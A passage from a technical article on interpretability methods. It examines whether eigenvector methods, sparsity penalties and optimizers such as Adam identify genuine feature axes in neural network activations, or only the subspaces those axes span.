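Finding all k directions therefore requires at least one neuron to start nearest to each of them. This is the coupon collector problem, and somewhat more than k·ln k neurons are enough when k is large. With ten directions and 50 neurons, the chance of missing at least one direction is at most about 5% under their bound.

The result changes when the directions are not orthogonal. Şimşek and colleagues consider k directions that all have the same dot product β with one another. When the response contains only the Hermite polynomial of order p, the average of all the directions becomes a local optimum once β exceeds (p − 2)/(k + p − 2). With fourth-order terms, this threshold is 0.5 (60 degrees) for two directions and 0.17 (about 80 degrees) for ten. In their simulations, neurons converged to the average when the directions were close enough together.

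Yuan's theorem covers these responses, since the directions are linearly independent and the terms aren't quadratic. The data determine the directions, but this training method can still return their average.

Part of the difficulty comes from the training objective, which rewards each neuron separately for correlating with the response. When Şimşek and colleagues used ordinary squared error instead, the neurons repelled each other. In one simulation with two orthogonal directions, training this way recovered a direction that no neuron had started near.

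### Recovering directions by querying the function

Many interpretability researchers believe that networks represent more features than a layer has dimensions, which they call superposition. The features' directions then cannot be linearly independent, so Yuan's theorem doesn't apply. Liu (2025), in *Provably Extracting the Features from a General Superposition*, proves that the directions can still be recoverable. Liu considers a sum of n ridge functions, where n may exceed the number of dimensions, and an algorithm that can choose any input and observe the output with a small error.

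The method uses the Fourier transform, which breaks a function into waves, each with a frequency vector that gives its direction and frequency. A ridge function varies only along its direction v, so its frequency vectors all lie on the line through the origin along v. A sum of n ridge functions gives n such lines. The algorithm searches for these lines one coordinate at a time. It uses products of outputs at pairs of inputs to estimate how much of the function lies in each slice of frequency space, then discards the empty slices. Once the first two coordinates are fixed, at most one line passes close to those values, so the number of candidates stays manageable.

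Liu proves that this finds every direction whose response function is not close to linear, up to sign and a small error. The number of queries grows polynomially with the number of features, the dimension and the required accuracy. The proof assumes that no two directions are nearly parallel and that each response function has bounded slope everywhere. Liu concludes that features in superposition are identifiable as long as their responses are nonlinear.

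Liu's theorem needs the bounded slope as well as the nonlinearity. The three fourth powers 60 degrees apart are nonlinear ridge functions in superposition, but their directions are not identifiable. The theorem excludes them because the slope of z⁴ grows without limit.

If we replace z⁴ with a straight line wherever |z| is greater than 1, the slope is bounded, so the theorem applies. Inside the unit circle, however, the response is still 9/8 times |x|⁴, which does not depend on the direction of x, so only queries outside the circle can reveal the three directions. Liu's algorithm makes such queries because it draws inputs from a Gaussian much wider than the region of interest.

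For a trained network, that means feeding later layers activations far from any that real inputs produce, and the response must stay almost exactly additive there too. It also means experimenting on the network, whereas researchers usually estimate a network's features from its activations or weights, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes. Liu points to evidence that no efficient algorithm can match the result using only passively collected samples.

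### When the response is not additive

All these guarantees assume additivity. *Learning sum of diverse features* explicitly assumes that the target is a sum of ridge functions. A two-layer network satisfies this assumption by construction, with the first-layer weights as directions. Deeper networks can multiply or gate features, so whether their activations are additive is an empirical question.

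Finding a good subspace does not show that the response is additive, because additive and non-additive responses can depend on the same plane. The analyst can test for additivity on a given pair of axes by comparing the response at four points. If the response F is additive, then F(a, b) − F(a′, b) − F(a, b′) + F(a′, b′) is zero for every choice of values. For smooth functions, this is equivalent to the mixed second derivative being zero. *Recovering Risk-Neutral Moments from Options* (2026) cites a more general criterion, due to Lin and Pinkus (1993), for deciding whether a function is a sum of ridge functions in given directions.

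Suppose the true response is z₁z₂², where z₁ and z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The four-point difference between 0 and 1 on each axis is 1, so the response isn't additive on these axes. An additive model on these axes explains only 33% of the variance. The best additive model with orthogonal axes uses the diagonals and explains 83%, although the simplest description of the response uses z₁ and z₂.

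Dropping the orthogonality requirement improves the fit and makes the axes more misleading. The additive function

[(z₂ + 0.1z₁)³ − (z₂ − 0.1z₁)³]/0.6 = z₁z₂² + z₁³/300

explains more than 99.99% of the variance. Its directions are linearly independent, its terms are cubic, and they span exactly the right plane. But both directions lie within 6 degrees of the z₂ axis, so an analyst would probably report two near-copies of one feature and miss z₁ altogether.

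Comparing this fit with an unrestricted one on held-out data would reveal almost nothing, because any realistic amount of noise would hide the difference. The fitted terms are more informative. At z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 2, the two cubic terms each have magnitude 13.3 and cancel exactly. Large terms that nearly cancel along nearly parallel directions are a reason to doubt that the response is additive.

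## How eigenvector methods pick axes

Many standard methods for fitting an index model build a square matrix from the data and report its eigenvectors as directions, so the axes depend on the choice of matrix. For the product response x₁x₂ with independent standard normal inputs, sliced inverse regression finds no directions, principal Hessian directions returns the 45-degree axes u and v, and the average gradient outer product (AGOP) returns axes set by sampling noise.

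### Why the output looks like a list of features

An eigenvector of a matrix M is a nonzero vector w that M only rescales, so that Mw = λw, where λ is the eigenvalue. The matrices in these methods are all symmetric, so each has a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. When no eigenvalue is negative, the top eigenvector is the unit vector that maximizes wᵀMw. Each later eigenvector maximizes it among unit vectors at right angles to all the earlier ones.

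Eigenvector software returns a list of orthogonal directions ranked by eigenvalue. Any symmetric matrix produces such a list, even a matrix of pure noise, so the list alone doesn't show that the directions are separate features in order of importance. If two eigenvalues are equal, every unit vector in the plane of their eigenvectors is also an eigenvector, and the software returns an arbitrary orthogonal pair from that plane.

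### Sliced inverse regression

Ordinary regression predicts the response from the inputs. Sliced inverse regression instead looks at the average input for each level of the response. Lin, Zhao and Liu (2018), in *On Consistency and Sparsity for Sliced Inverse Regression in High Dimensions*, describe the procedure:

1. Center the inputs and sort the observations by their response.
2. Cut the sorted data into slices of equal size.
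3. Average the inputs within each slice.
4. Multiply each slice average by its own transpose, and average the resulting matrices.
5. Take the top k eigenvectors and multiply them by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix Σ.

A linear response y = β·x + noise with Gaussian inputs shows why this works. The average input at response y is yΣβ/var(y), so all slice averages lie along Σβ, and the last step turns Σβ into β. With several indices, the slice averages trace a curve, and the eigenvectors are the principal axes of that curve. The top eigenvector is the direction in which the average input shifts most as the response changes, and that direction need not have any separate role in the link function.

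Lin and colleagues prove results only about the span of the directions. Their results require the curve to extend into every dimension of the subspace (a coverage condition).

The product fails this condition completely. Reversing the signs of both x₁ and x₂ changes neither the response nor the probability of the input. The inputs at each level of y therefore come in opposite pairs and average to zero. *Asymptotics for SAVE* states more generally that sliced inverse regression fails when the link is a symmetric function of the projections.

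A program would still return eigenvectors, but they would be noise. With 10,000 observations in ten slices, sampling error in the slice averages gives the matrix an expected value of the identity divided by 1,000, which has the same eigenvalue in every direction, inside the plane or outside it.

Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) compares the covariance of the inputs across slices. It finds the plane but can't find axes within it, because the SAVE matrix is a multiple of the identity there. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves the response unchanged, so the matrix's two diagonal entries are equal. Flipping the sign of x₁ only reverses the order of the slices, so the off-diagonal entry is zero.

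The large number of entries in activations poses a further problem. Lin and colleagues prove that sliced inverse regression is consistent only if the ratio of inputs to observations goes to zero. With a few hundred prompts and several thousand activation entries, the inputs far outnumber the observations. Lin and colleagues address this problem by screening out coordinates that seem irrelevant, which assumes that the relevant directions involve only a few of the original coordinates.

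### Principal Hessian directions

The Hessian of a function is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describes how the function curves. If f(x) = g(Wx), the Hessian of f is WᵀHW, where H is the Hessian of g, so all the curvature lies in the index subspace. The same is true of the average Hessian, but as djhsu (2023) points out, it isn't obvious how to estimate that average from samples of x and y, which contain no derivatives.

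Li (1992), in *On Principal Hessian Directions for Data Visualization and Dimension Reduction*, solved this with Stein's lemma, a property of the Gaussian distribution. For standard normal inputs, the average Hessian equals the average of (y − E[y])xxᵀ. The analyst subtracts the mean response, weights each matrix xxᵀ by the result, averages, and takes the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value. (Neuroscientists use a close relative, spike-triggered covariance.)

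For x₁x₂, the mixed second derivative is 1 everywhere and the two pure second derivatives are zero. Within the plane, the average Hessian has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0). Its eigenvectors are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1)/√2, with eigenvalue −1. These are the axes u and v. The eigenvalues are far apart, so more data would make the estimates of both directions more precise. But their absolute values are equal, so noise would determine which direction came first in a ranking by absolute value.

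An eigendecomposition rewrites any quadratic function as weighted squares along orthogonal axes, so principal Hessian directions would return u and v even if a network computed the response by multiplying x₁ and x₂. Precise estimates of u and v are therefore not evidence that the network computes the response as a difference of energies.

Cook and Li show that the method still gives directions in the central mean subspace under conditions weaker than normality, but the matrix is then no longer the average Hessian. Their alternative, the iterative Hessian transformation, needs fewer conditions. It starts from the vector of least-squares coefficients and repeatedly multiplies it by Li's matrix. For the product, the starting vector is zero, so every later vector is also zero.

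### The average gradient outer product

The gradient of f at x is the vector of its slopes along each input coordinate. Multiplying this vector by its transpose gives a matrix, and averaging that matrix over the inputs gives the average gradient outer product (AGOP), M. For any unit vector w, wᵀMw is the average squared slope of f along w, so the top eigenvector of M is the direction along which f changes most by this measure. In practice, the analyst fits a predictor and uses its gradients.

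The gradient of x₁x₂ is (x₂, x₁), so its outer product has x₂² and x₁² on the diagonal and x₁x₂ off it. For standard normal inputs these average to 1, 1 and 0, so the AGOP is the identity within the plane and every direction in it is a top eigenvector.

A real sample never gives exactly the identity. For a symmetric 2-by-2 matrix with diagonal entries a and c and off-diagonal entry b, the top eigenvector lies at an angle θ from the first axis, where

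tan 2θ = 2b/(a − c),

and 2θ lies between 0 and 180 degrees if b is positive and between −180 and 0 if b is negative. Suppose that 2,500 inputs give a = 1.02, c = 0.99 and b = 0.02, which are typical errors for a sample of that size. Then tan 2θ = 0.04/0.03, so θ is about 27 degrees. The eigenvalues are 1.03 and 0.98. Another sample with b = −0.02 would put the top eigenvector at −27 degrees, 53 degrees away from the first.

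The identity has dropped out of the formula for the angle, so the angle depends only on the errors. With 100 times as much data, the errors would be about a tenth as large, but the angle would be just as unpredictable. For Gaussian inputs and exact gradients, every angle is equally likely at any sample size.

The input distribution also affects which axes the method picks. If x₁ and x₂ were always +1 or −1, their squares would always be 1. Then a would equal c, and even a tiny error in b would put the top eigenvector at exactly 45 or −45 degrees. The analyst would get u and v every time and could easily mistake this for a discovery about the response.

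### Axes that the response identifies and the matrix misses

The product has no uniquely correct axes, but these matrices can also miss axes that the response does identify. Let f = φ(x₁) + φ(x₂), where φ is even, so φ(−z) = φ(z). The gradient is (φ′(x₁), φ′(x₂)). Both diagonal entries of the AGOP are the average of φ′(z)². The off-diagonal entry is the average of φ′(x₁) times the average of φ′(x₂), and both averages are zero because φ′(−z) = −φ′(z). The AGOP is again a multiple of the identity.

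For φ(z) = z⁴, the matrix is 240 times the identity, although the function's four peaks around the unit circle identify both axes. The matrix contains only the average products of pairs of slopes, which aren't enough to locate the peaks.

The table compares the three methods with unlimited data, with the eigenvalues in brackets for the average Hessian and the AGOP.

| Response | Sliced inverse regression | Average Hessian | AGOP |
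|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | Nothing | u and v (1 and −1) | Any axes in the plane (1 and 1) |
| x₁⁴ + x₂⁴ | Nothing | Any axes in the plane (12 and 12) | Any axes in the plane (240 and 240) |
| x₁³ + x₂³ | u only | Nothing (0 and 0) | u and v (36 and 18) |

The last row is the most worrying because an analyst would see a stable, clearly ranked pair of directions, neither of which is an axis of the additive model. The additive form of x₁³ + x₂³ identifies x₁ and x₂ as its axes, but the AGOP returns the diagonals, with the top eigenvalue twice the other. Both terms increase with their inputs, so moving along the diagonal x₁ = x₂ raises them together and gives the steepest average slope.

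AGOP finds the right axes in some cases. For 2x₁⁴ + x₂⁴, the AGOP matrix is diagonal with entries 960 and 240, so its eigenvectors are the x₁ and x₂ axes. This requires the terms to have different strengths, and it relies on the inputs being independent and at least one term having an average slope of zero.

### Eigenvalue gaps

The Davis–Kahan theorem bounds how far noise can move an eigenvector. In one common form, the sine of the angle between the true and estimated top eigenvectors is at most 2ε/δ, where ε is the size of the error matrix (the most it can stretch a unit vector) and δ is the gap between the top two eigenvalues of the true matrix. If ε is 0.05 and δ is 1, the sine is at most 0.1, which is about 6 degrees. If ε and δ are both 0.05, the bound is 2, which gives no information because a sine never exceeds 1.

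The theorem also applies to whole subspaces, where the relevant gap is between the smallest eigenvalue inside the subspace and the largest one outside it. For the product with many irrelevant inputs, the eigenvalues of the AGOP are 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. The plane is easy to estimate because the gap after the second eigenvalue is 1, but the axes within it are not, because the first two eigenvalues are equal.

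A large gap makes an eigenvector reproducible, but the cubic example shows that a reproducible eigenvector can still be a mixture of two features.

### Rescaling the inputs

An analyst can create a gap between the eigenvalues by changing the units. Suppose we record the first input in units half as large, so that x₁′ = 2x₁. The product is now x₁′x₂/2, and its slopes are x₂/2 and x₁. Their average squares are 0.25 and 1, so the top eigenvector of the AGOP is the x₂ axis, followed by the x₁ axis. If we instead stretch the data by a factor of two along u, the AGOP returns v followed by u. Both results would be stable across samples, but each choice of axes reflects the units we chose rather than anything about the response.

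Cook and Li give the rule for converting the central mean subspace from one set of linear coordinates to another, so analysts who use different units can still agree on the subspace. The eigenvectors those analysts compute generally do not convert into each other by this rule.

Standardizing the inputs first removes the dependence on units but makes the axes depend on the data set, because inputs that are uncorrelated over one collection of prompts may be correlated over another. Activations have no obvious natural scale, so an analyst who reports an AGOP eigenvector should state whether they standardized the activations and on which prompts.

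### What the theorem on kernel regression guarantees

In their May 2026 paper, Zhu and colleagues use the Davis–Kahan theorem to prove the result mentioned earlier, that the gradients of a fitted kernel predictor can reveal the index subspace before the predictor is accurate. They bound the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces by

4 × (error in the AGOP)/(smallest eigenvalue inside the subspace).

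The error includes sampling noise and any part of the target matrix that lies outside the true subspace. The bound requires every direction in the subspace to have a clearly positive eigenvalue, but those eigenvalues can be equal. It gives no guarantee about any single eigenvector.

One of the paper's test problems shows why a stronger guarantee requires more assumptions. The response is z₁z₂ + ½(z₁² − 1)(z₂² − 1), where z₁ and z₂ are two projections of a 100-dimensional input. Its slope along z₁ is z₂ + z₁(z₂² − 1), which for Gaussian inputs has an average square of 1 + 2 = 3. The slope along z₂ has the same average square, and the product of the two slopes averages zero. The AGOP within the plane is therefore three times the identity, which has no unique top eigenvector.

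Zhu and colleagues scored their fits by the largest angle between the subspaces. The angle, averaged over ten trials, became small as the sample grew, even while the test error remained relatively large. Zhu and colleagues make no claim about axes, but these experiments support their claim about subspaces.

### Recursive Feature Machines

*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Recursive Feature Machine (RFM), the algorithm through which the AGOP became widely used in interpretability. RFM alternates between fitting a kernel predictor, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with the training inputs, and computing the AGOP of that predictor. The next predictor uses this matrix M to measure the distance between inputs x and z as the square root of (x − z)ᵀM(x − z), so differences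 along directions that affected the prediction count for more.

The algorithm came from the observation that, for a neural network layer with weight matrix W, WᵀW is roughly proportional to the AGOP of the network with respect to that layer's input. In networks trained on four face-classification tasks, the correlation between the two matrices in the first layer was between 0.970 and 0.998. But rotating W leaves WᵀW unchanged, just as with the structural probe's matrix B. The match is therefore evidence about which directions a layer amplifies, and by how much, but not about what its individual neurons represent.

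The matrix can also be informative without its eigenvectors. In a network trained to detect lipstick, the diagonal entries of the AGOP, one per pixel, were largest around the eyes. Replacing the lips in every test image with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22 points. This finding did not depend on a choice of axes because the pixels were already a meaningful basis, but activation space usually has no comparable basis.

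Repeating the two steps strengthens the relevant directions. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, one round stretches every direction in the index subspace by a factor of at least √(1 + κ/η) relative to the irrelevant ones. κ is a lower bound on the eigenvalues inside the subspace, and η is a small constant that the algorithm adds to keep other directions from vanishing. If the eigenvalues inside the subspace are equal, every direction in it stretches equally, so the stretching does not single out an axis.

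Later rounds may still favour some directions over others. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Drusvyatskiy (2024), in *Linear Recursive Feature Machines provably recover low-rank matrices*, analyse a version with linear predictors that can raise the AGOP to a power between rounds. This changes the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. For example, squaring the AGOP turns an eigenvalue ratio of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1. They prove that the algorithm's fixed points are the critical points of an objective that favours solutions with few active directions, and that higher powers strengthen this preference.

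That is useful if the true structure has few directions, but it also means that one dominant eigenvalue after several rounds may partly reflect the algorithm's bias toward few directions. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) adds noise and regularization to the linear version, and the sequence of matrices then depends on both as well as on the data. None of these results proves the same behaviour for the kernel version used on language models, so it seems sensible to check how the eigenvalues change from round to round.

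### Concept vectors in language models

Beaglehole and colleagues use RFMs as the layer-by-layer concept predictors described earlier, and take the top eigenvectors of the AGOP as concept vectors. They can keep several of these for detection. For steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change the model's output, they use only the top eigenvector at each layer.

Steering with RFM vectors often worked well. In one test, models were asked to restate a Python program and steered to write it in JavaScript instead, and the RFM vectors got the best overall ratings of five methods. Of 15 top-rated programs tested by hand, 14 ran and passed at least five test cases. But all the methods did about equally well on translation between human languages.

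The detection results were also mixed when each method used only its best layer. F1 scores combine missed cases and false alarms, with 1 being perfect. With Llama-3.1-8B, RFM had a higher F1 score than linear regression on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests (0.814 compared with 0.783), but a lower one on ToxicChat, a benchmark of toxic prompts (0.566 compared with 0.648).

Two follow-ups from 2026 also use the top eigenvector. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested 512 concepts, including fears, moods and personas, on Llama-3.1-8B. Every prompt ended with the same few formatting tokens. They could steer 49.3% of the concepts when they always took activations from the marker that closes the header of the assistant's turn. Choosing the token separately at each layer,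 according to how much attention it paid to the words that introduced the concept, raised this to 78.2%.

The researchers then replaced the 0/1 labels with the amount of attention, and success rose above 90%. This large improvement shows how much the vector depends on the analyst's choices. For fears, the top eigenvector for the same concept gave 74.5% success when they took activations from the marker that opens the header, but 10.3% when they took them from the marker that closes it.

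*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* keeps the top eigenvector as the direction but learns how strongly to add it at each token. Across 11 tasks, this raised average accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B from 65.1% to 86.5%. With a fixed strength, the eigenvector did worse on three of the four models tested than a much simpler vector, the difference between the average activations with and without the concept.

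The same paper also tested random directions. With learned strengths, steering with a random Gaussian direction reached 72.4% on Qwen2.5-7B, so successful steering is fairly weak evidence that a direction is special. Detection separated the RFM directions from random ones more clearly, with average accuracies across layers of 96.1% and 66.4%. At the best layer for each task, the accuracies were closer, at 98.9% and 92.4%. The detection results are good evidence that the top eigenvector carries information about the concept, but they leave open whether a second direction carries different information about it, or whether a rotated pair would do equally well.

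### When one dominant eigenvalue is enough

Using eigenvectors as axes is clearly justified when the response depends on a single index. If f(x) = g(w·x), the gradient is always a multiple of w, so the average gradient outer product (AGOP) is wwᵀ times the average of g′(w·x)². This matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector is w up to sign.

In practice, the other eigenvalues are not exactly zero, so the top one should exceed the second by much more than the estimation error. If the eigenvalues are 10 and 1 and the error has size 0.5, the Davis–Kahan bound keeps the top eigenvector within about 6 degrees of its true position. If they are 1.1 and 1, the same error makes the bound useless, and the analyst should report the plane spanned by the top two eigenvectors. The fitted predictor must also be able to use more than one direction. A logistic regression's AGOP has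 one nonzero eigenvalue whatever the truth, because its gradient can only point along its weight vector.

Even a dominant eigenvalue from a flexible predictor is evidence only about the direction in which the response changes most. Suppose the response is the sum of ten features, max(0, x₁) + … + max(0, x₁₀), with independent standard normal inputs. Each feature's slope is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the AGOP has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere. Its top eigenvalue is 2.75 and the other nine are 0.25.

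The top eigenvalue is eleven times as large as any other, and its eigenvector gives equal weight to all ten inputs. Adding that vector to the input would tend to raise all ten features, so it could steer the response very effectively. But its cosine with each feature's own direction is only 0.32, so naming it after any one feature would be wrong.

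## How initialization, penalties and the optimizer pick axes

Many index models are fitted without decomposing a matrix. The analyst initializes W and the parameters of the link function randomly, then adjusts both in small steps that reduce the prediction error. With plain gradient descent, the random initialization determines the direction of the axes. An L1 penalty instead ties the axes to the coordinates of the activations, and the Adam optimizer makes the whole fit depend on the coordinates of the weights.

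### Gradient descent and the random start

Suppose the link function begins with a matrix A, so that the prediction is f(AWx). For any rotation R, replacing W with RW and A with ARᵀ leaves the prediction unchanged, because ARᵀRW = AW. If G is the gradient of the error with respect to W at the original point, then by the chain rule the gradient at the rotated point is RG. A gradient step of size η therefore takes RW to RW − ηRG = R(W − ηG), which is R times the result of the original step. The step for A works the same way.

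The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the two runs make identical predictions throughout and their final axes differ by exactly R. A training rule with this property is called rotation-equivariant. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2024) gives a short proof of this property for stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates each gradient from a small batch of data. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) proves it for factored models like this one, including when training uses momentum, which adds up past gradients.

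In the earlier three-dimensional example, if one run ended with the axes w₁ and w₂, a run from a suitably rotated start would end with v₁ and v₂. Analysts usually draw the starting weights independently from a Gaussian distribution, which is unchanged by rotation, so the second start is as likely as the first. Every orientation of the final axes is therefore equally likely, however much data there is.

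This argument holds only if the matrix A is applied directly to the indices, as it can be in Xu and Yu's networks, whose first layer is linear. If the model passes each index through its own curve, as an additive model does, rotating W changes the function, so the axes may be identifiable from the data.

### Squared weights and absolute weights

Analysts often add a penalty on large weights to the prediction error. The L2 penalty, the sum of the squared entries of W, stays the same when the basis is rotated. For example, the plane spanned by the first two coordinate axes in four dimensions has the basis (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), with a penalty of 2. Rotating this basis by 45 degrees gives approximately (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) and (−0.71, 0.71, 0, 0). The four nonzero entries each have a square of 0.5, so the penalty is still 2. This holds for any rotation R because multiplying each column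 of W by R preserves the column's length and therefore its sum of squares.

The L2 penalty can still remove some of the freedom. Without a penalty, any invertible matrix could replace R if the link function compensated. Singh proves that, of these matrices, only rotations preserve the total sum of squares for every pair of factors. The penalty can therefore rule out stretched or skewed bases, and it also favours solutions with fewer directions, but it doesn't distinguish between rotations of the same basis.

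The L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the entries, can pick axes. It is 2 for the coordinate basis and 4 × 0.707 = 2.83 for the basis turned by 45 degrees. At an angle θ it is 2(|cos θ| + |sin θ|), which is 2.56 at 20 degrees and lowest at 0 and 90 degrees. Since the prediction error is the same at every angle, even a very weak L1 penalty makes the coordinate basis optimal.

An L1 penalty can pick axes even when the plane doesn't contain two coordinate axes. In the three-dimensional example, the L1 norms of w₁ = (1, 0, 0) and w₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8) add up to 2.4, while those of v₁ and v₂ add up to 3.36. The penalty selects w₁ and w₂, which have as few nonzero coordinates as this plane allows.

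### When sparse axes reflect the network

The penalty selects different axes if we record the same activations in different coordinates. Suppose we replace the first two activation entries with the 45-degree coordinates u and v from the product example. The plane and the information in it stay the same, but the penalty is now 2 for the u and v axes and 2.83 for the x₁ and x₂ axes. We can therefore learn something about the network from the sparse axes only if its original coordinates are meaningful in themselves.

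Where a network applies a nonlinear function to each coordinate separately, the coordinate axes form a privileged basis, meaning one that the network's own computation singles out. ReLU, for example, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the axes are rotated 45 degrees clockwise, the same point has coordinates (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Rotating the coordinates before the ReLU would therefore change what the network computes. A sparse axis in this basis involves only a few of the network's neurons.

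That still doesn't mean each neuron represents one concept. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) notes that interpreting single neurons has had some success, but neurons often respond to several unrelated features. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) reviews studies that found neurons that represent single concepts and others that found no alignment, and describes an emerging consensus that networks have at least some tendency to align.

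The case for meaningful axes is weaker in the residual stream of a transformer, the running vector to which each layer adds its output. Layers read from it and write to it through matrices, which could absorb a rotation. An L1 penalty on residual-stream activations would still produce sparse-looking axes, but those axes might reflect only the choice of coordinates.

The size of the L1 penalty helps distinguish these cases. A unit vector along a single neuron has an L1 norm of 1, while a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions has an L1 norm of about 51 (the square root of 2 × 4,096/π), rarely varying by more than 1%. Every orthonormal basis of a random plane therefore has a total L1 norm of about 102. The penalty still selects the basis with the lowest total, but the differences between bases are tiny and due to chance. In a plane spanned by two neurons, the best basis has a total of 2, which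 is 21% less than the average over all rotations. An analyst who reports sparse axes should also report how much lower their total L1 norm is than that of other bases of the same subspace.

### The orthogonal structural probe

An L1 penalty can also give no preference to individual neurons, depending on where the analyst applies it. Limisiewicz and Mareček's orthogonal structural probe rotates a BERT activation by a learned matrix Vᵀ, then scales each rotated coordinate by a factor dᵢ. In some experiments, they added an L1 penalty on these factors, λ(|d₁| + |d₂| + …), to the training objective.

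This penalty applies after V rotates the activations. If we rotated all of BERT's activations before fitting, V could undo that rotation without changing any dᵢ, so the penalty would be the same. The penalty therefore limits how many directions the probe uses but doesn't favour directions that lie along neurons. Removing V, which forces the directions to lie along BERT's own coordinates, made the predictions much worse in the comparison described earlier.

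For predicting a word's depth in the parse tree, the unpenalized probe used only 137 of its 1,024 dimensions. Raising λ to 0.005, 0.05 and 0.1 cut this to 26, 2 and 1. With one direction, the rank correlation with the true depths was still 0.822, compared with 0.858 for the full probe. The one-direction probe is a single-index model, so only the sign of its direction is arbitrary. Predicting distances between words took more directions: at the strongest penalty the probe kept 14, and the correlation fell from 0.842 to 0.746.

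Axes from separately trained probes are hard to compare because each probe learns its own rotation. Limisiewicz and Mareček therefore trained probes for several tasks with one shared rotation V and a separate list of dᵢ for each task. Some probes predicted syntactic depth and distance, and others predicted positions in WordNet's tree of word meanings, where "dog" lies below "animal". At layer 16, the probes for syntactic depth and distance used 62 and 126 dimensions and had 48 in common. Neither shared any dimensions with the two WordNet probes, which used 20 and 131.

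The last result does not depend on interpreting individual axes. If two sets of axes from one orthonormal basis have no axis in common, they span perpendicular subspaces, and rotating the basis within each subspace does not change this. The shared V does restrict the probes, since any two of their directions must be identical or perpendicular. But joint training on all tasks barely lowered the best correlations (from 0.858 to 0.852 for syntactic depth), so the restriction seems to have had little effect on performance. Limisiewicz and Mareček claim only that BERT encodes these two tree structures separately, not that syntax and word meaning are unrelated in BERT.

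### Why Adam is different

Limisiewicz and Mareček trained their probes with Adam, which *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) still describes as the dominant optimizer for training large language models. For each weight, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a weight with consistently small gradients moves about as far as one with large gradients.

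On the first step, Adam moves every weight with a nonzero gradient by almost exactly the learning rate. If a weight vector has gradient (0.9, 0.1), gradient descent moves it along a line about 6 degrees from the first axis, while Adam moves it along the 45-degree diagonal. Adam's direction depends on the choice of coordinates because Adam squares each entry of the gradient, and squaring the entries before a rotation gives a different result from squaring them after.

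A small example from Singh shows that the difference affects predictions as well as axes. The model's output is the dot product of two weight vectors, and the error is half the squared output. Both vectors start at (1, 0), and the learning rate is 0.1. One step of either gradient descent or Adam moves both vectors to (0.9, 0), so the output falls from 1 to 0.81.

Rotating both starting vectors by 45 degrees, to (0.707, 0.707), leaves the output at 1, and gradient descent again lowers it to 0.81. Adam subtracts 0.1 from each entry, which gives (0.607, 0.607) and an output of 0.737, so two models that started as the same function now differ.

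Adam is equivariant to some changes of basis, since reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs only reorders or flips its updates. In an index model, the order of the rows of W in the analyst's array is arbitrary. Any bias Adam introduces toward particular rotations of those rows therefore comes from the array and corresponds to nothing in the network under study.

### Nine optimizers on one problem

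To test how much this matters, Singh studied models that learn a matrix as a product UVᵀ. Such a model maps an input x to U(Vᵀx), so it is a multi-index model with several outputs and a linear link, and its directions are the columns of V. Replacing (U, V) with (UQ, VQ), for any rotation Q, leaves the product and the loss unchanged.

Singh proves that an update rule based only on the current gradient G respects this symmetry exactly when the update has the form H(GGᵀ)G, where H is a matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. The entries of GGᵀ are dot products between rows of G, and rotating the rows doesn't change them. Gradient descent has this form, but Adam's rescaling does not. The basic step of Muon, a newer optimizer, sets all the nonzero singular values of the update to one and also has this form.

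The experiment used a hidden 40-by-40 matrix of rank three, so it uses only three directions. The optimizers had 462 measurements of it, each a randomly weighted sum of its 1,600 entries, so infinitely many matrices fitted the data. U and V could represent up to 40 directions and started near zero. Singh ran nine optimizers with three random seeds each until they fitted the measurements almost perfectly, then compared each fitted matrix with the hidden one. A recovery error of 0 means a perfect match, and an all-zero matrix would score 1. The effective rank measures how many directions the fitted matrix uses.

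| Optimizer | Respects rotation | Recovery error (mean ± standard deviation) | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Yes | 0.000 ± 0.000 | 3.0 |
| Gradient descent | Yes | 0.131 ± 0.037 | 4.5 |
| Adam with one shared scale | Yes | 0.201 ± 0.038 | 5.4 |
| Shampoo | Yes | 0.286 ± 0.039 | 7.0 |
| Lion | No | 0.425 ± 0.085 | 10.6 |
| Signum | No | 0.445 ± 0.070 | 7.8 |
| RMSProp | No | 0.527 ± 0.083 | 12.8 |
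| Adafactor | No | 0.543 ± 0.083 | 10.7 |
| Adam | No | 0.573 ± 0.055 | 14.4 |

The two groups didn't overlap. The worst run in the first group had an error of 0.313, and the best in the second had 0.337. The last column may matter most for an index model, because an analyst using Adam might conclude that the response depends on about 14 directions when it depends on three.

The clean split does not hold in every setting. Singh used the learning rate with the best recovery for each optimizer, and choosing the fastest rate instead put Muon in the wrong group. On larger matrices, up to 256 by 256, Shampoo with fixed settings did worse than Adam at four of five sizes. Signum, which breaks the symmetry, recovered the matrix almost perfectly when given twice as many steps. The other seven optimizers kept their predicted order on average.

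Breaking the symmetry is not the main reason Adam recovers poorly. A modified Adam that used one scale within each row of U and V respected the symmetry but still scaled rows differently. This reduced the error to 0.461, only about 30% of the way from ordinary Adam's error to that of Adam with one shared scale. Another rule that respected the symmetry had an error of 0.61, worse than ordinary Adam's.

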